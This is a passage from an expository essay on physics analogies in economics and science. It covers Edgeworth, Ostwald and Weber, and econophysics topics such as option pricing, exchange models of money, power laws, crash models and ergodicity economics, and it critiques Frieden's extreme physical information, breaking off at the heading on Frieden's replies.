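Edgeworth still drew practical conclusions. He compared society to engines that must share a fixed supply of fuel, and argued that people with a greater capacity for pleasure should receive more of the means to it, so utilitarianism does not automatically favour equality. The argument also depends on how much pleasure each person gets from the last unit of those means. Total output is greatest when the last unit of fuel yields the same energy in every engine that receives some, and an engine that is more efficient overall may still produce less energy from its last unit.

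The analogy with mechanics has a harder problem than how to measure pleasure. Planets always move according to the principles of mechanics, whereas people can fail to promote happiness, and ethical advice has a point only because they can. Edgeworth suggests that souls may continually be realising the maximum energy of pleasure, as particles realise their own maximum energy. A utilitarian would then have nothing to recommend. But if souls do not always realise that maximum, the mechanical principle does not describe them, and the duty to maximise happiness needs some other support.

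### Ostwald, Weber and the gap between fact and value

*L'economia matematica ed il nuovo manuale del prof. Pareto*, Volterra's review of Pareto, illustrates this gap with an example from the mathematician Émile Borel. Someone who wants to light a room calculates that gas will cost 30 francs a month and electricity 32. The figures settle the choice only if the person has already adopted a rule. Someone who had resolved to take the cheaper option must choose gas, but someone who had resolved to take electricity unless it cost over 5 francs more must choose electricity.

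The German chemist Wilhelm Ostwald also tried to derive the rule from physics. He believed that energy was the basic stuff of the world, and in a 1909 book he measured the progress of civilisation by how efficiently people turn raw energy into useful forms. He later condensed this into an "energetic imperative", the title of his 1912 book: waste no energy, but put it to use.

The sociologist Max Weber reviewed the 1909 book that year and objected that values cannot be derived from physical quantities. In one of his examples, a power loom can use more energy than a hand loom to make the same cloth, once the coal is counted, but manufacturers adopted it because weaving with it cost less. Energy efficiency and economic efficiency can therefore conflict, and physics does not determine which of them matters or whether the cloth was worth making.

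Ostwald's rule can be defended as practical advice because, whatever a person's purposes are, energy saved on one is available for another. But saving energy may use more labour, time or materials, as the hand loom does, and somebody has to decide how much each of these is worth. Calling energy "wasted" already involves such a decision. We can measure how much heat a concert hall loses on a winter evening, but whether that heat was wasted depends on what the concert was worth.

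## Statistical physics applied to markets and wealth

Econophysics applies the methods of statistical physics to economies. The physicist H. Eugene Stanley coined the word in 1996, but people in finance had used the mathematics of diffusion long before then. Most work in econophysics concerns the prices of financial assets and the distribution of income and wealth, where data are plentiful.

### Option prices and the heat equation

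The French mathematician Louis Bachelier treated price changes as a random walk in 1900, five years before Albert Einstein used similar mathematics for Brownian motion, the jittering of particles suspended in a liquid. As Jhun, Palacios and Weatherall recount in *Market Crashes as Critical Phenomena?* (2017), Bachelier's work went largely unnoticed until the 1950s. In 1959 the physicist M. F. M. Osborne independently proposed Brownian motion as a model of returns. He applied it to the logarithm of the price so that prices could not become negative. Paul Samuelson and Eugene Fama later supplied an economic reason for the randomness. If a price already reflects all available information, it changes only in response to news, which nobody can predict.

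In 1973 Fischer Black and Myron Scholes used Osborne's kind of model to price options. A call option is the right to buy a share on a later date at a price K agreed now. Their argument works even for a share with only two possible future prices. Suppose the share costs 100 today and will be worth either 120 or 90 when the option expires, K is 100, and interest rates are zero. The option will pay 20 or nothing. Someone who buys two thirds of a share and sells one option ends up with 80 − 20 = 60 if the share rises, and with 60 if it falls. A position certain to be worth 60 must cost 60 today, because otherwise traders could make a riskless profit (arbitrage). Two thirds of a share costs 66.67, so the option costs 6.67, whatever the probability that the share will rise.

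Black and Scholes assumed a price S that moves continuously, dS = μS dt + σS dW, where μ is the average growth rate, σ is the volatility and dW is a Gaussian random step. A trader who keeps adjusting the number of shares can still cancel all the risk, so the position must earn the riskless interest rate r. The value of the option, V(S, t), therefore satisfies

∂V/∂t + ½σ²S² ∂²V/∂S² + rS ∂V/∂S − rV = 0.

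The growth rate μ has dropped out, just as the probability did in the simple case. Now let s be the time left until expiry, and substitute V = e^(−rs) u(x, τ), with x = ln S + (r − σ²/2)s and τ = σ²s/2. Most of the terms cancel and leave

∂u/∂τ = ∂²u/∂x²,

which is the equation for heat spreading along a rod.

Time runs backwards from the expiry date, and the option's payoff replaces the initial temperature. The graph of the payoff has a sharp corner at the strike price K. The price curve is rounder there the more time is left, just as a sharp temperature profile smooths out. The standard solution of the heat equation then gives the price as an average of the possible payoffs, weighted by a bell curve.

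Physics contributed this solution technique, but the reasons to believe the equation in finance are economic. The heat equation holds in a metal rod because heat flows from hot to cold in proportion to the temperature gradient and none of it disappears. It holds in a market if prices follow the assumed random walk, traders can hedge continuously, and someone will exploit any riskless profit. Black and Scholes derived it from those assumptions, so the transfer meets Humphreys' standard for templates, and economists can check each assumption separately.

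The Gaussian step fails the check because large price changes are far more common than a bell curve allows, a pattern known as fat tails. If daily returns were Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 per cent, a one-day loss of 5 per cent or more would occur about once in 14,000 years of trading, but the Dow Jones index fell by 22.6 per cent on 19 October 1987.

Such jumps also undermine the hedge, which cancels the risk only while the price moves in small steps. If the price drops from 100 to 80 at once, the trader has no time to adjust the holding, and the no-arbitrage argument no longer gives a unique option price. The volatility σ is not constant either, since large changes tend to follow large changes. Traders still use the Black-Scholes formula, but they enter different volatilities for options on the same share with different values of K, although the model allows only one volatility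 per share.

The physicist Joseph McCauley notes in *Response to "Worrying Trends in Econophysics"* that replacing the bell curve with a fat-tailed one makes option prices infinite. If the logarithm of the price has a power-law tail, the average price is infinite. McCauley's group keeps the diffusion equation but lets the strength of the diffusion depend on price and time, which can produce fat tails without abandoning the rest of the method.

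### Money as energy

Drăgulescu and Yakovenko (2000), in *Statistical mechanics of money*, made a more literal comparison with physics. They applied the Boltzmann distribution to money because one person in a trade gains the money that the other loses, just as one gas molecule in a collision gains the energy that the other loses, and ordinary people are not allowed to print more money.

Let P(m) be the probability density for a person to hold an amount m. If two people's holdings are independent, the density for the pair is P(m₁)P(m₂). If trade preserves their total and makes every division of it equally likely, this product can depend only on m₁ + m₂. The exponential has this property, and the result is

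P(m) = (1/T) e^(−m/T),

where the "temperature" T is the average amount of money per person. The share of people with more than m is e^(−m/T). In a population with a mean of 100, e^(−3), or about 5 per cent, hold more than 300, and between them they have about a fifth of all the money. Half the population has less than 69.

In the simulations, everyone began with the same amount of money. The computer repeatedly picked two people at random, chose one as the winner and moved some money from the loser to the winner, unless the loser could not pay. Holdings spread out, piled up near zero and settled into the exponential distribution. The size of the stakes affected only how long this took. The same distribution appeared when some people acted as firms that borrowed, paid wages and sold products. When Drăgulescu and Yakovenko let people run up debts of 800 in a population with mean holdings of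 1,000, T rose to 1,800 and holdings became more unequal. The model therefore shows that luck alone can make identical people very unequal, even when every bet is fair.

Conservation alone does not produce the exponential distribution. If the loser of each trade hands over a fixed third of their money, the total is still conserved, but the distribution has a different shape, with very few people left with almost nothing. The derivation fails because a trade and its reverse are no longer equally likely. Drăgulescu and Yakovenko discuss this case themselves, so their opening statement that conserved money "must follow" the exponential law is too strong.

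The model also omits much of what economists study. A farmer who grows more apples becomes richer without making anyone poorer, but the model has no production that adds to wealth. Drăgulescu and Yakovenko acknowledge that material wealth is not conserved and need not follow their law. Credit is harder to deal with, because when a bank lends someone 1,000, the borrower has 1,000 more to spend. They keep the total amount of money constant by counting the debt as −1,000, but official statistics do not define money this way, so data for testing the model are hard to find.

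The model also leaves out choice. It assumes that everyone who needs a product and has enough money buys it. If production costs are ignored, a monopolist would therefore earn the most by charging exactly T for any product, whether a loaf of bread or a car. In the model, 37 per cent of people can afford that price.

Researchers have mostly compared the model with incomes. Yakovenko reports in *Statistical mechanics approach to the probability distribution of money* (2010) that incomes follow an exponential distribution for most of the population. In *Modelling Inequality* (2018), Thébault, Bradley and Reutlinger put the share at about 90 per cent, with a power law for the top 10 per cent. These findings support the model less than they seem to, because income is money received over a year, while the model describes the money a person holds at one moment. A lognormal curve, in which the logarithm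 of income follows a bell curve, can also fit the bulk of incomes well.

The exponential distribution fails for the rich. With a mean of 100, it puts only one person in 22,000 above 1,000 and nobody on Earth above 10,000. A later model adds savings to correct this. Each person i keeps back a fixed fraction λᵢ of their money from every trade, and if these fractions vary enough between people, the simulated distribution has a power-law tail.

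The tail comes from the savings rates that the modellers put in. In a steady state, people on average win back as much as they stake, so the average stake, (1 − λ)m, is the same for everyone. Average money is therefore proportional to 1/(1 − λ). If savings rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the share of people with more than m falls as 1/m, which is a power law. The richest people in this model are those who stake almost nothing. A tail predicted from measured savings rates would be better evidence.

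Economists have objected more to the trades than to the fit. One critic compared the trades to burglary, and Thomas Lux pointed out that anyone slightly averse to risk would refuse to take part. Thébault and colleagues answer that unrealistic assumptions do not automatically discredit a model, since the standard theory of gases treats molecules as hard spheres, although physicists know when that simplification is harmless. It is less clear whether the model can treat money as conserved. The money supply hardly changes during a single trade, but it may change appreciably while a whole population settles into the exponential distribution, and neither side has established how long that takes. Measuring each person's share of the total instead would guarantee conservation, but the model would no longer describe absolute incomes.

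Thébault and colleagues also find that economists have made the same complaint about a fellow economist's model. David Champernowne published a random model of incomes in 1953, and five years later Jacob Mincer objected that such models ignore individual choice. Thébault and colleagues reach no firm verdict, but they suggest that the exchange models might explain how such a distribution could arise. That seems fair for the exponential part of the distribution. But the models don't help a government reduce inequality, because nothing in them corresponds to schooling, wages or inheritance.

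### Power laws and better statistics

In a power law, the share of cases larger than x falls as x^(−α), so doubling x always divides the share by the same number. Vilfredo Pareto found this pattern in high incomes in the 1890s, and Samuelson later stated a "Pareto Law" that the distribution of income stays the same at all times, regardless of changes in institutions or taxes. The economist Alberto Bisin called this "obviously not true" in a conversation with the physicist Jean-Philippe Bouchaud (Stone Center, University of Chicago, 2025). Thomas Piketty has pointed out that a power law can describe both Scandinavia in the 1970s, where the top tenth received slightly more than 20 per cent of income, and the United States in the 2000s, where it received about 50 per cent. The power-law form may persist while α, which determines the inequality, changes a great deal.

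Many claims to have found a power law rest on a plot of the logarithm of frequency against the logarithm of size. A power law gives a straight line on this plot, but a lognormal distribution can look straight too, because it gives a parabola and a short piece of a wide parabola is nearly straight. If the natural logarithm of size has a standard deviation of 3, the slope of the lognormal curve changes by only about 0.26 over a tenfold range of sizes.

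In 2009 Aaron Clauset, Cosma Shalizi and Mark Newman proposed a stricter procedure for testing power laws. It estimates where the power law begins and the exponent that makes the data most probable, then checks whether artificial data drawn from that power law fit it as badly as the real data do. It also compares the power law with alternatives such as the lognormal. They applied the procedure to 24 data sets that researchers had described as power laws. Seven failed the test, including the fortunes of the 400 richest Americans, and a lognormal fitted many of the others about as well as a power law did.

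Financial returns still show fat tails when analyzed with better statistics, but they don't have a common tail exponent. McCauley gives exponents from about 2 to 7, depending on the market, so there is no shared value for universality to explain.

### Crashes as critical points

Anders Johansen, Olivier Ledoit and Didier Sornette proposed in 2000 that a stock market approaches a crash as a magnet approaches its critical temperature. Their model, which Jhun and colleagues examine in detail, begins with ordinary economics. Investors will hold a share that might crash only if its price rises fast enough to compensate them. If a crash would wipe out 20 per cent of the price and has a 1 per cent chance of happening today, they need a gain of about 0.2 per cent today. Let h(t) be the hazard rate, the chance of a crash per unit of time if none has happened yet. Then

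log[p(t)/p(t₀)] = k ∫ h(t′) dt′,

where the integral runs from t₀ to t and k is a constant.

The physics comes in with the formula for h. Near its critical temperature, a magnet's susceptibility grows as a power of the distance from that temperature, and the three modellers assumed that the hazard rate behaves in the same way in time:

h(t) ≈ B|t − t_c|^(−α),

where t_c is the most probable time of the crash and α lies between 0 and 1. They motivated this with a network of traders who either buy or sell and who imitate their neighbours, as in the Ising model, but they did not derive the formula from the network. Since prices seem to oscillate faster and faster before a crash, they also allowed α to be a complex number. This gives

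log p(t) ≈ log p_c − (k/β)(t_c − t)^β {B₀ + B₁ cos[ω log(t_c − t) + φ]},

where β is 1 minus the real part of α. Each swing is shorter than the last by the same factor. If ω is 2π, for example, the cosine could peak 100, 37, 14 and 5 days before t_c.

The specific shape of this curve is a prediction, but the oscillations were assumed. The curve has seven adjustable quantities, so it is easy to fit to a single bubble. Comparing different crashes is a stricter test. Johansen and colleagues wrote that if large crashes are critical points, β and ω should have comparable values each time. The exponents for the 1987 and 1997 crashes differed by less than 5 per cent, but the exponent for the 1929 crash was substantially different. In 2003 Hans-Christian Graf von Bothmer and Christian Meister fitted the formula to 88 years of Dow Jones data and found no characteristic value of β.

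Jhun and colleagues accept that crashes do not form a universality class, and that the renormalization group therefore cannot justify the model. Sornette replied that crashes are out-of-equilibrium transitions, for which universality is weaker even in physics. Jhun and colleagues instead defend the model by arguing that networks of imitators often produce power laws, so a good fit makes it more plausible that traders cause crashes by imitating one another, without any outside shock. If so, regulators could try to prevent crashes by interfering with the imitation.

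This defence works only if a good fit is hard to get by other means, which is doubtful with seven adjustable quantities. Jhun and colleagues set aside the empirical disputes to study the model's logic, so they do not settle this. Kirill Ilinski has objected that a sudden market-wide wave of imitation is implausible, because some traders act within minutes and fund managers over years. The model also does not explain why the herd rushes to sell rather than buy. Sornette's group has also published forecasts in real time. If someone counts the false alarms as well as the hits, these are a fairer test, because nobody can adjust the curve afterwards.

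### Four complaints and the replies

In *Worrying trends in econophysics* (2006), four economists who had worked alongside the physicists, including Gallegati and Keen, complained that econophysicists did not know the economics literature, resisted rigorous statistics and expected universal regularities in many areas of economic life. They also objected to models that conserve money or income as physical collisions conserve energy. They argued that income in an industrial economy comes from production, so a model of pure exchange cannot explain it.

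They also credited the field with real discoveries. Econophysicists had confirmed fat tails beyond doubt, and had used random matrix theory to examine correlations between share prices. For 500 shares there are nearly 125,000 such correlations, and investors must estimate them from limited data. Random matrix theory predicts what the table of correlations would look like if it contained only noise. Much of the real table matched this prediction, which is a problem for theories that tell investors to build portfolios from it.

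In his reply for the physicists, McCauley conceded that the conservation of money is "a silly assumption" in an age of credit, though he added that most of the leading groups did not make it. He also agreed that statistical physicists expect universal exponents without reason. But he refused to take guidance from economics textbooks because, he argued, their models of production and exchange have no empirical basis. He also defended the physicists' neglect of formal statistics. He argued that econometricians choose a model in advance and force the data to fit it, whereas his group starts from histograms of market returns and deduces a model from them.

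The same reply contains a strong argument against this last position. McCauley stresses that many different models can fit the same finite data set. If so, looking at a histogram cannot show which model is right, and researchers have all the more reason to compare rival models formally.

Shalizi, a statistician trained in statistical physics, thought that the four economists had not gone far enough. In his blog post *Why Oh Why Can't We Have Better Econophysics?* (2007), he partly blames physicists' education. Physicists learn to analyse simulations, where they can improve a disappointing result by running the program for longer, but they don't learn how to draw conclusions from scarce data. They also spend years studying phase transitions, where crude models succeed, and come to expect such models to succeed elsewhere.

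Shalizi's main example is the minority game, in which players repeatedly choose 0 or 1 and those on the less popular side win. Each player follows whichever of a few fixed look-up tables would have done best so far. Physicists could solve this game with methods developed for disordered magnets, and some applied the results to financial markets. But psychologists and economists had already studied how people choose in competitive situations, and people's behaviour looked nothing like the look-up tables. This mismatch would not matter if somebody had proved that realistic players belong to the same universality class as the players in the game, but Shalizi knew of no such proof.

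Shalizi also says that the field's real successes used only fairly elementary probability, which economists could have learned themselves. This is a little unfair to the physicists who developed much of random matrix theory to describe the energy levels of heavy nuclei. He considers mainstream economics' assumption of perfectly rational agents false too, but he compares mainstream economics to classical physics, which is also false and still works well within limits.

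He cites the economist John Sutton as a better example of how to learn from physics. Thermodynamics sets an upper limit on the efficiency of any heat engine, whatever its design, and the limit depends only on two temperatures. Sutton looked for similar limits on the structure of industries. He derived inequalities that must hold across a wide class of economic models, then showed that real industries satisfy them. Sutton borrowed a strategy for reasoning when details are missing, which did not require him to define an economic temperature.

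Ormerod (2016), one of the four economists who made the original complaints, revisited them in *Ten years after "Worrying trends in econophysics"*. He found that weak statistics and ignorance of the economics literature were still obstacles to the acceptance of econophysics. He added that physicists seemed to think good science would be enough to win over policy makers, who respond to incentives like everybody else. He saw openings for the field in models of how people behave online, in the role of networks in the business cycle and in better measures of digital output.

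Bouchaud placed more of the blame on economists in *Econophysics* (Europhysics News, 2019). The article cites the 2003 declaration by Robert Lucas, a leading theorist of rational expectations, that the central problem of preventing depressions had been solved, five years before the financial crisis. The crisis is a reason to distrust models in which everybody calculates perfectly, but it does not show that any particular model from physics would have done better.

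### Ergodicity economics

Ergodicity, another concept borrowed from statistical physics, has been used to study how a person should make risky choices. A quantity is ergodic if its average over a long time equals its expected value, the average over all possible states weighted by their probabilities. The physicist Ole Peters (2019) argues in *The Ergodicity Problem in Economics* that economists have wrongly assumed this equality when studying wealth.

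Suppose a fair coin toss increases your wealth by 50 per cent or reduces it by 40 per cent. The expected factor is (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05, a gain of 5 per cent per round. But over many rounds, heads and tails come up about equally often, and one of each multiplies your wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. The typical factor per round is therefore √0.9, or about 0.95. If many people each start with 1,000 and play 100 rounds, the average final wealth is about 131,500, but the median is about 5. Only 14 per cent of players end up ahead, and a few very large fortunes account for the high average.

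Economists usually invoke a utility function for money to explain why a person might refuse such a bet. Daniel Bernoulli proposed the logarithm in 1738. On average the bet changes ln x by ½ ln 0.9 ≈ −0.05, so someone with Bernoulli's utility would decline it. Peters reaches the same answer without appealing to psychology. When gains and losses multiply wealth, ln x grows at a steady average rate, so maximising the growth of ln x maximises what a person has in the long run. When gains and losses are fixed sums, wealth itself grows at a steady average rate, so the person should maximise expected wealth. People who seem timid in one situation and bold in another may only be responding to different conditions.

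Peters acknowledges that gamblers have known the growth criterion since John Kelly published it in 1956, and describes his contribution as a new way of framing it. For multiplicative bets, the calculation is identical to maximising expected logarithmic utility, as Collins notes in *Risk and loss aversion in ergodicity economics*. In *'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience* (2023), the mathematical economist Alexis Akira Toda also interprets the programme as growth-rate optimisation, and criticises it for producing few testable implications. But unlike Bernoulli's version, Peters's gives everyone the same curve and predicts that the curve will change when the rules of the game change.

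The dispute about foundations is about what an expected value means. Peters thinks averaging over outcomes makes sense only if a person can share winnings with copies of themselves in parallel universes, or if the average also holds over time. In *The time interpretation of expected utility theory* (2018), Peters and Alexander Adamou consider someone whose utility is proportional to wealth. In the coin game, this person's expected utility grows by 5 per cent a round, but the utility they experience almost certainly shrinks by about 5 per cent a round in the long run.

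Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020), in *Economists' views on the ergodicity problem*, reply that expected utility is a rule for ranking choices, including choices a person makes only once. The rule doesn't require anyone to receive the average, and it assumes nothing about what happens over time. Its standard justifications start from conditions on consistent preferences and don't involve repetition or parallel universes. The economists are right on this point. Peters has shown that expected wealth can be a bad guide to a person's future, but he hasn't shown that expected utility theory assumes otherwise.

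They also construct a case in which following the growth criterion would be a terrible choice. You have $10,000 and face three rounds. Process A divides your wealth by 1,000 every round, leaving you with a thousandth of a cent. Process B multiplies your wealth by 10 every round, but with a 1 in 10,000 chance each time of multiplying it by 10^(−200,000) instead. With B you have a better than 99.9 per cent chance of finishing with $10 million. But B's average growth, measured in powers of ten, is about −19 a round, compared with −3 for A, so A ranks higher under the growth criterion.

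Peters could answer that the criterion applies to the long run, and that three rounds are too few for B's rare disaster to become likely. That answer would limit the theory considerably, because many important decisions come up only a few times. The example is an equal problem for Bernoulli's logarithm, which leads to the same choice, but economists can choose a different utility function.

### Testing whether people adapt

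The two theories make different predictions when the same people face both kinds of game. Researchers usually describe a person's caution by a number η, which is 0 for someone who maximises expected wealth and 1 for someone who maximises its expected logarithm. If each person has a fixed utility function of current wealth, η should be the same in both games. According to Peters, η should be 0 when stakes are fixed sums and 1 when they are fractions of wealth.

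In *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans* (2019), Meder, Rabe and colleagues tested this on 18 people in Copenhagen. In each of two sessions, participants started with about $150 and made 312 choices between pairs of coin-toss gambles. The gains and losses were shown as pictures whose meanings participants had learned beforehand. People were more cautious in the multiplicative session, with values of η close to those that maximise growth.

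Doctor and colleagues found several weaknesses in this study. The experimenters carried out only 10 of the 312 choices at the end of each session, and replaced sequences that took the final amount below zero or above about $560. Expected utility theory should therefore apply to the final payment, not to each choice in isolation. People also find multiplicative effects harder to judge and tend to be cautious when unsure of the odds, which alone could explain the shift.

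In *The influence of ergodicity on risk affinity of timed and non-timed respondents*, Vanhoyweghen, Verbeken and colleagues (2022) gave 81 people 80 choices, mostly between a safer and a riskier bet with the same expected value. They showed the bets as numbers rather than pictures and put some people under time pressure. In the additive game, time pressure made no difference. In the multiplicative game, where the safer bet always gave faster growth, people under pressure chose it more often than the others (p = 0.00007). Vanhoyweghen and colleagues infer that people's intuition favours growth. But the study compared hurried with unhurried people, so it is only indirect evidence that anyone adapts to the game. Only the six players with the most money at the end won a prize, which may also have encouraged everyone to gamble.

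*Ergodicity transformations predict human decision-making under risk* (Skjold, Steinkamp and colleagues, 2026) reports the strongest test so far. Peters is a co-author, but the team registered the design and analysis before collecting any data. Participants started with 1,000 points and made 160 choices in each kind of game. Each choice took effect immediately, and participants could see their wealth on the screen throughout. Their final payment was proportional to the points they had left. The researchers planned to stop once they had at least 50 participants and the data favoured one model by a factor of more than 10. They stopped at 58, with the evidence favouring the growth model.

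This answers much of the criticism of the first experiment and is hard to reconcile with people applying one fixed curve to their current wealth. It also answers Toda's charge that the theory has few testable implications, at least for this prediction. But Skjold and colleagues say they tested a specific interpretation of expected utility theory, and a different one might fit the results. Suppose someone has logarithmic utility for their final wealth. In the multiplicative game, they would judge every bet by its effect on the logarithm, as Peters predicts. In the additive game, a stake of 400 points is large compared with the initial 1,000 but small compared with what 160 good choices might earn, so the same person could accept it almost as if their utility were linear, without changing their utility function.

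## Extreme physical information

Bachelier, Irving Fisher and the econophysicists carried mathematics from physics into economics. B. Roy Frieden, an optical scientist at the University of Arizona, started from Fisher information, a quantity from statistics, and argued that most of physics follows from it. In his 1998 book, *Physics from Fisher Information*, he set out to derive the equations of quantum mechanics, electromagnetism, gravity and statistical mechanics by a single procedure, which he called extreme physical information. He and his colleagues later applied it to tumours, share prices and human societies. *An Unexpected Union*, a review in SIAM News, predicted that people would discuss the ideas for generations. Other reviewers noticed that the user has to supply one of the procedure's terms, and doubted that Frieden could find it without already knowing the answer.

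### What Fisher information measures

The statistician R. A. Fisher, who was not related to the economist Irving Fisher, devised the measure in the 1920s. It describes how precisely data can pin down an unknown quantity. If θ is the true value and p(y|θ) is the probability density for a reading y, the Fisher information is

I = ∫ (∂ ln p/∂θ)² p dy.

The Fisher information I is large when a small change in the parameter θ would noticeably change the readings. Its main use is in the Cramér-Rao bound, under which no unbiased estimate of θ, meaning one that is right on average, can have a variance below 1/I.

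The proof is short. Let t(y) be the estimate. Because it is unbiased, ∫ (t − θ) p dy = 0 for every θ. Differentiating with respect to θ gives

∫ (t − θ)(∂ ln p/∂θ) p dy = 1.

By the Schwarz inequality, the square of this integral is at most the variance of t multiplied by I, so that product is at least 1.

Suppose someone weighs a stone n times on scales whose errors follow a bell curve with variance s². For one reading y of a stone with true weight θ, ∂ ln p/∂θ = (y − θ)/s², and the average of its square is 1/s². Information from independent readings adds up, so n readings carry n/s², and no unbiased estimate of the weight can have a variance below s²/n. If s is 2 grams, an unbiased estimate from 100 readings cannot have a standard error below 0.2 grams. The plain average reaches this limit, so no other unbiased method can have a lower variance. A biased estimate can, since answering "70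 grams" whatever the scales show gives a variance of zero.

In *Laboring to Bring Forth a Mouse*, a 2000 review of Frieden's book, Shalizi points out that Fisher information has the same role in physics as in geology or the study of fungi. It limits what researchers can learn from data, but it is not part of the content of any of these sciences. Frieden claimed that it is part of the content of physics.

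### From measurement error to a Lagrangian

Frieden assumes that the error x = y − θ has the same distribution wherever the measured object is. The density then depends only on x, and the information becomes ∫ p′(x)²/p(x) dx. Now write p = q², as in quantum mechanics, where squaring the size of a wave function gives a probability. Since p′ = 2qq′,

I = 4 ∫ q′(x)² dx.

Most Lagrangians in physics contain a term of this kind, the square of a first derivative. For a particle it is the kinetic energy, ½mq̇². The square is there because the basic equations of physics are mostly second-order. To make ∫ q′² dx stationary, one differentiates q′² with respect to q′, which gives 2q′, and then with respect to x, which gives 2q″. The resemblance Frieden noticed is therefore real. David Lavis and Ray Streater (2002) are among his harshest critics, but in an essay review also called *Physics from Fisher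 Information* they consider this use of Fisher information to be of some importance.

Making the Fisher information I stationary by itself gives q″ = 0, so q is a straight line, and q² cannot be a probability density over an unlimited range. For a particle, the same equation describes uniform motion with no forces. More interesting results require a second term.

Frieden's second term is the "bound information" J, which he describes as the information in the phenomenon itself, whereas I is the information that reaches the data. He combines them as

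K = I − J

and requires K to be stationary. Since a measurement cannot extract more information than there is, he adds that I = κJ, where κ is at most 1. In his derivations, κ comes out as 1 for quantum theories and usually as ½ for classical ones.

### The free term

Suppose someone already knows that they want the equation q″ = f(q). Let J = ∫ j(q) dx. Then K = ∫ [4q′² − j(q)] dx, which is stationary when

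8q″ = −dj/dq.

Choosing j(q) = −8 ∫ f(q) dq therefore produces the desired equation for any f. For a weight on a spring, f = −q and j = 4q². For a pendulum, f = −sin q and j = −8 cos q. With several unknown functions, the forces must also pass the cross-derivative test for a potential, which Volterra and Slutsky used in economics. Requiring J ≥ I does little to restrict the choice of j, because over a finite range, adding a positive constant to j raises J without changing the equation.

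The requirement that K be stationary excludes hardly anything, and the physics depends on how J is chosen. Frieden explains in the University of Arizona's *Source Information J* (2016), part of an online essay about his work, that I always has the same form, while J generally has a different form for each phenomenon. His programme needs a way to find J without starting from the known law.

The method in Frieden's 1998 book includes a stronger version of I = κJ, which requires the integrands on the two sides to be equal at every point, not just the integrals. Lavis and Streater report an objection from Tom Kibble, who also reviewed the book, that once J is fixed, there is no reason for the functions that satisfy the pointwise condition to be the same as those that make K stationary.

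The two conditions can conflict badly, as they do for the spring. With j = 4q², making K stationary gives q″ = −q, whose solutions are sine waves. The pointwise condition gives 4q′² = 4κq², whose solutions grow or decay exponentially. Only q = 0 satisfies both. Frieden sometimes treats the two conditions as separate sources of valid laws. He obtains two relativistic equations for quantum particles this way, the Klein-Gordon equation by varying K and the Dirac equation from the pointwise condition. But the user then also has to choose which condition to apply.

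### Schrödinger's equation

Lavis and Streater follow several of Frieden's derivations line by line. One of them concerns a particle of mass m that moves along a line in a potential V(x) with fixed total energy W. Apart from a constant factor, the information is I = ∫ |ψ′(x)|² dx, where ψ is the wave function. A Fourier transform breaks ψ down into simple waves, each with a label μ and a strength φ(μ). In terms of these waves, the same information is

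(1/ħ²) ∫ μ² |φ(μ)|² dμ,

where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. Frieden uses this second expression as J. But it equals I for every possible ψ, so K is always zero, and requiring it to be stationary determines nothing.

Frieden saw the problem and rewrote J. He took μ to be the particle's momentum, so that the average of μ² is 2m times the average kinetic energy. He then replaced kinetic energy by W − V, total energy minus potential energy. This gives

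J = (2m/ħ²) ∫ [W − V(x)] |ψ(x)|² dx,

and making K stationary now gives −(ħ²/2m)ψ″ + Vψ = Wψ, which is Schrödinger's equation.

Lavis and Streater object that Frieden assumed what he was trying to prove. Nothing in the Fourier transform makes μ a momentum. Physicists either deduce that from Schrödinger's equation or assume it in order to obtain the equation. Replacing kinetic energy by W − V is also a problem, because finding where K is stationary requires comparing all the candidate wave functions, and the replacement is justified only for those that already solve the equation. With V = 0, for example, the rewritten J has the same value, 2mW/ħ², for every normalised ψ, while I grows without limit as ψ becomes more sharply peaked. The replacement therefore makes J a different quantity from I, and this is how the physics enters the derivation.

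They also suspect that Frieden brought in the constants of nature covertly. He introduced ħ as a scale factor when changing variables, and later argued that ħ must be a universal constant because J is. He obtained the speed of light by requiring the Fisher information I to keep its form when the coordinates change, but many transformations that have nothing to do with light also meet that requirement.

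### 1/f noise

In many signals, including the current through electronic components, slow fluctuations are stronger than fast ones, and the power S at frequency ω is roughly proportional to 1/ω. Engineers call this 1/f noise. Frieden derived it from an information I = 4 ∫ (1/S) dω and a bound information J = 4 ∫ F(S, ω) dω, with F to be found. His two conditions are

1/S² = −∂F/∂S and 1/S = κF.

Substituting the second into the first gives κ = 1 and F = 1/S. I and J are then identical, and S could be any function.

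Frieden substituted for only one of the two factors of 1/S, and got a formula for F that seemed to allow other values of κ. Lavis and Streater found that this formula satisfies the first condition only when κ = 1. Frieden had mentioned, as a "minor point", that his steps do not yield a spectrum for that value.

The 1/ω law actually comes from another assumption, that the spectrum has no preferred scale:

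S(ω) dω = S(ω/λ) dω/λ for every positive λ.

Setting λ = ω gives S(ω) = S(1)/ω in one line, without using Fisher information. The same is true of Frieden's law for the sizes of the universal physical constants, which he also based on an assumption about scale. He wrote that the significance of the number 1 was a mystery, but it results from his restricting the distribution to a range from 1/b to b, which puts half of the probability on each side of 1.

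The noise derivation would reach the same conclusion without the Fisher information, so the analogy adds nothing to it. The squared gradient does contribute to the derivation of Schrödinger's equation, but it plays the same role as kinetic energy in the ordinary Lagrangian.

### Comparison with ordinary mechanics

Frieden could reply that physicists also choose terms to fit, and Shalizi concedes this. In ordinary mechanics, he writes, the potential energy comes from "tradition, analogy and guess-work", and the symmetries it must respect do not determine it. He suspects that for every important Lagrangian, Frieden could find a J that gives the same equations, so he asks why anyone would prefer the new scheme.

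Better predictions would be one reason to adopt Frieden's formalism, but nearly all of his book rederives established theories, and its one claim to new physics concerns quantum gravity, where there are hardly any data. Shalizi finds the calculations no easier or harder than the usual ones. He gives no credit for unifying physics, since physicists can already say that all dynamics is about energy and gauge fields, and some of Frieden's derivations are laborious routes to results that are straightforward without them. He would have been impressed by a real link between physics and statistics, but Frieden needs K to get his equations, and statisticians have no use for K. The book also leaves out Noether's theorem, which physicists would be sorry to lose.

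Shalizi's comparison doesn't explain why a guessed potential is respectable when a guessed J is not. Choosing a term to fit one answer is fine if it then has to fit others. Newton's law of gravity fits the planets, and the same formula applies to comets and moons that nobody used in choosing it. In 1846 astronomers found Neptune close to where calculations based on the law had placed an unseen planet. A J that copies a successful potential would make the same predictions, but the credit would belong to the potential. A J that someone constructs afresh for each known law has passed no such test.

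NYU's *Physics from Fisher Information*, a set of lecture slides on the book, accepts Lavis and Streater's finding that Frieden's method of fixing J fails. On this view, his principle does not derive any physics and is at most a way of interpreting the Lagrangians that physicists already have. Such an interpretation could still interest philosophers, who have long wondered why actions should be stationary.

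### Frieden's replies

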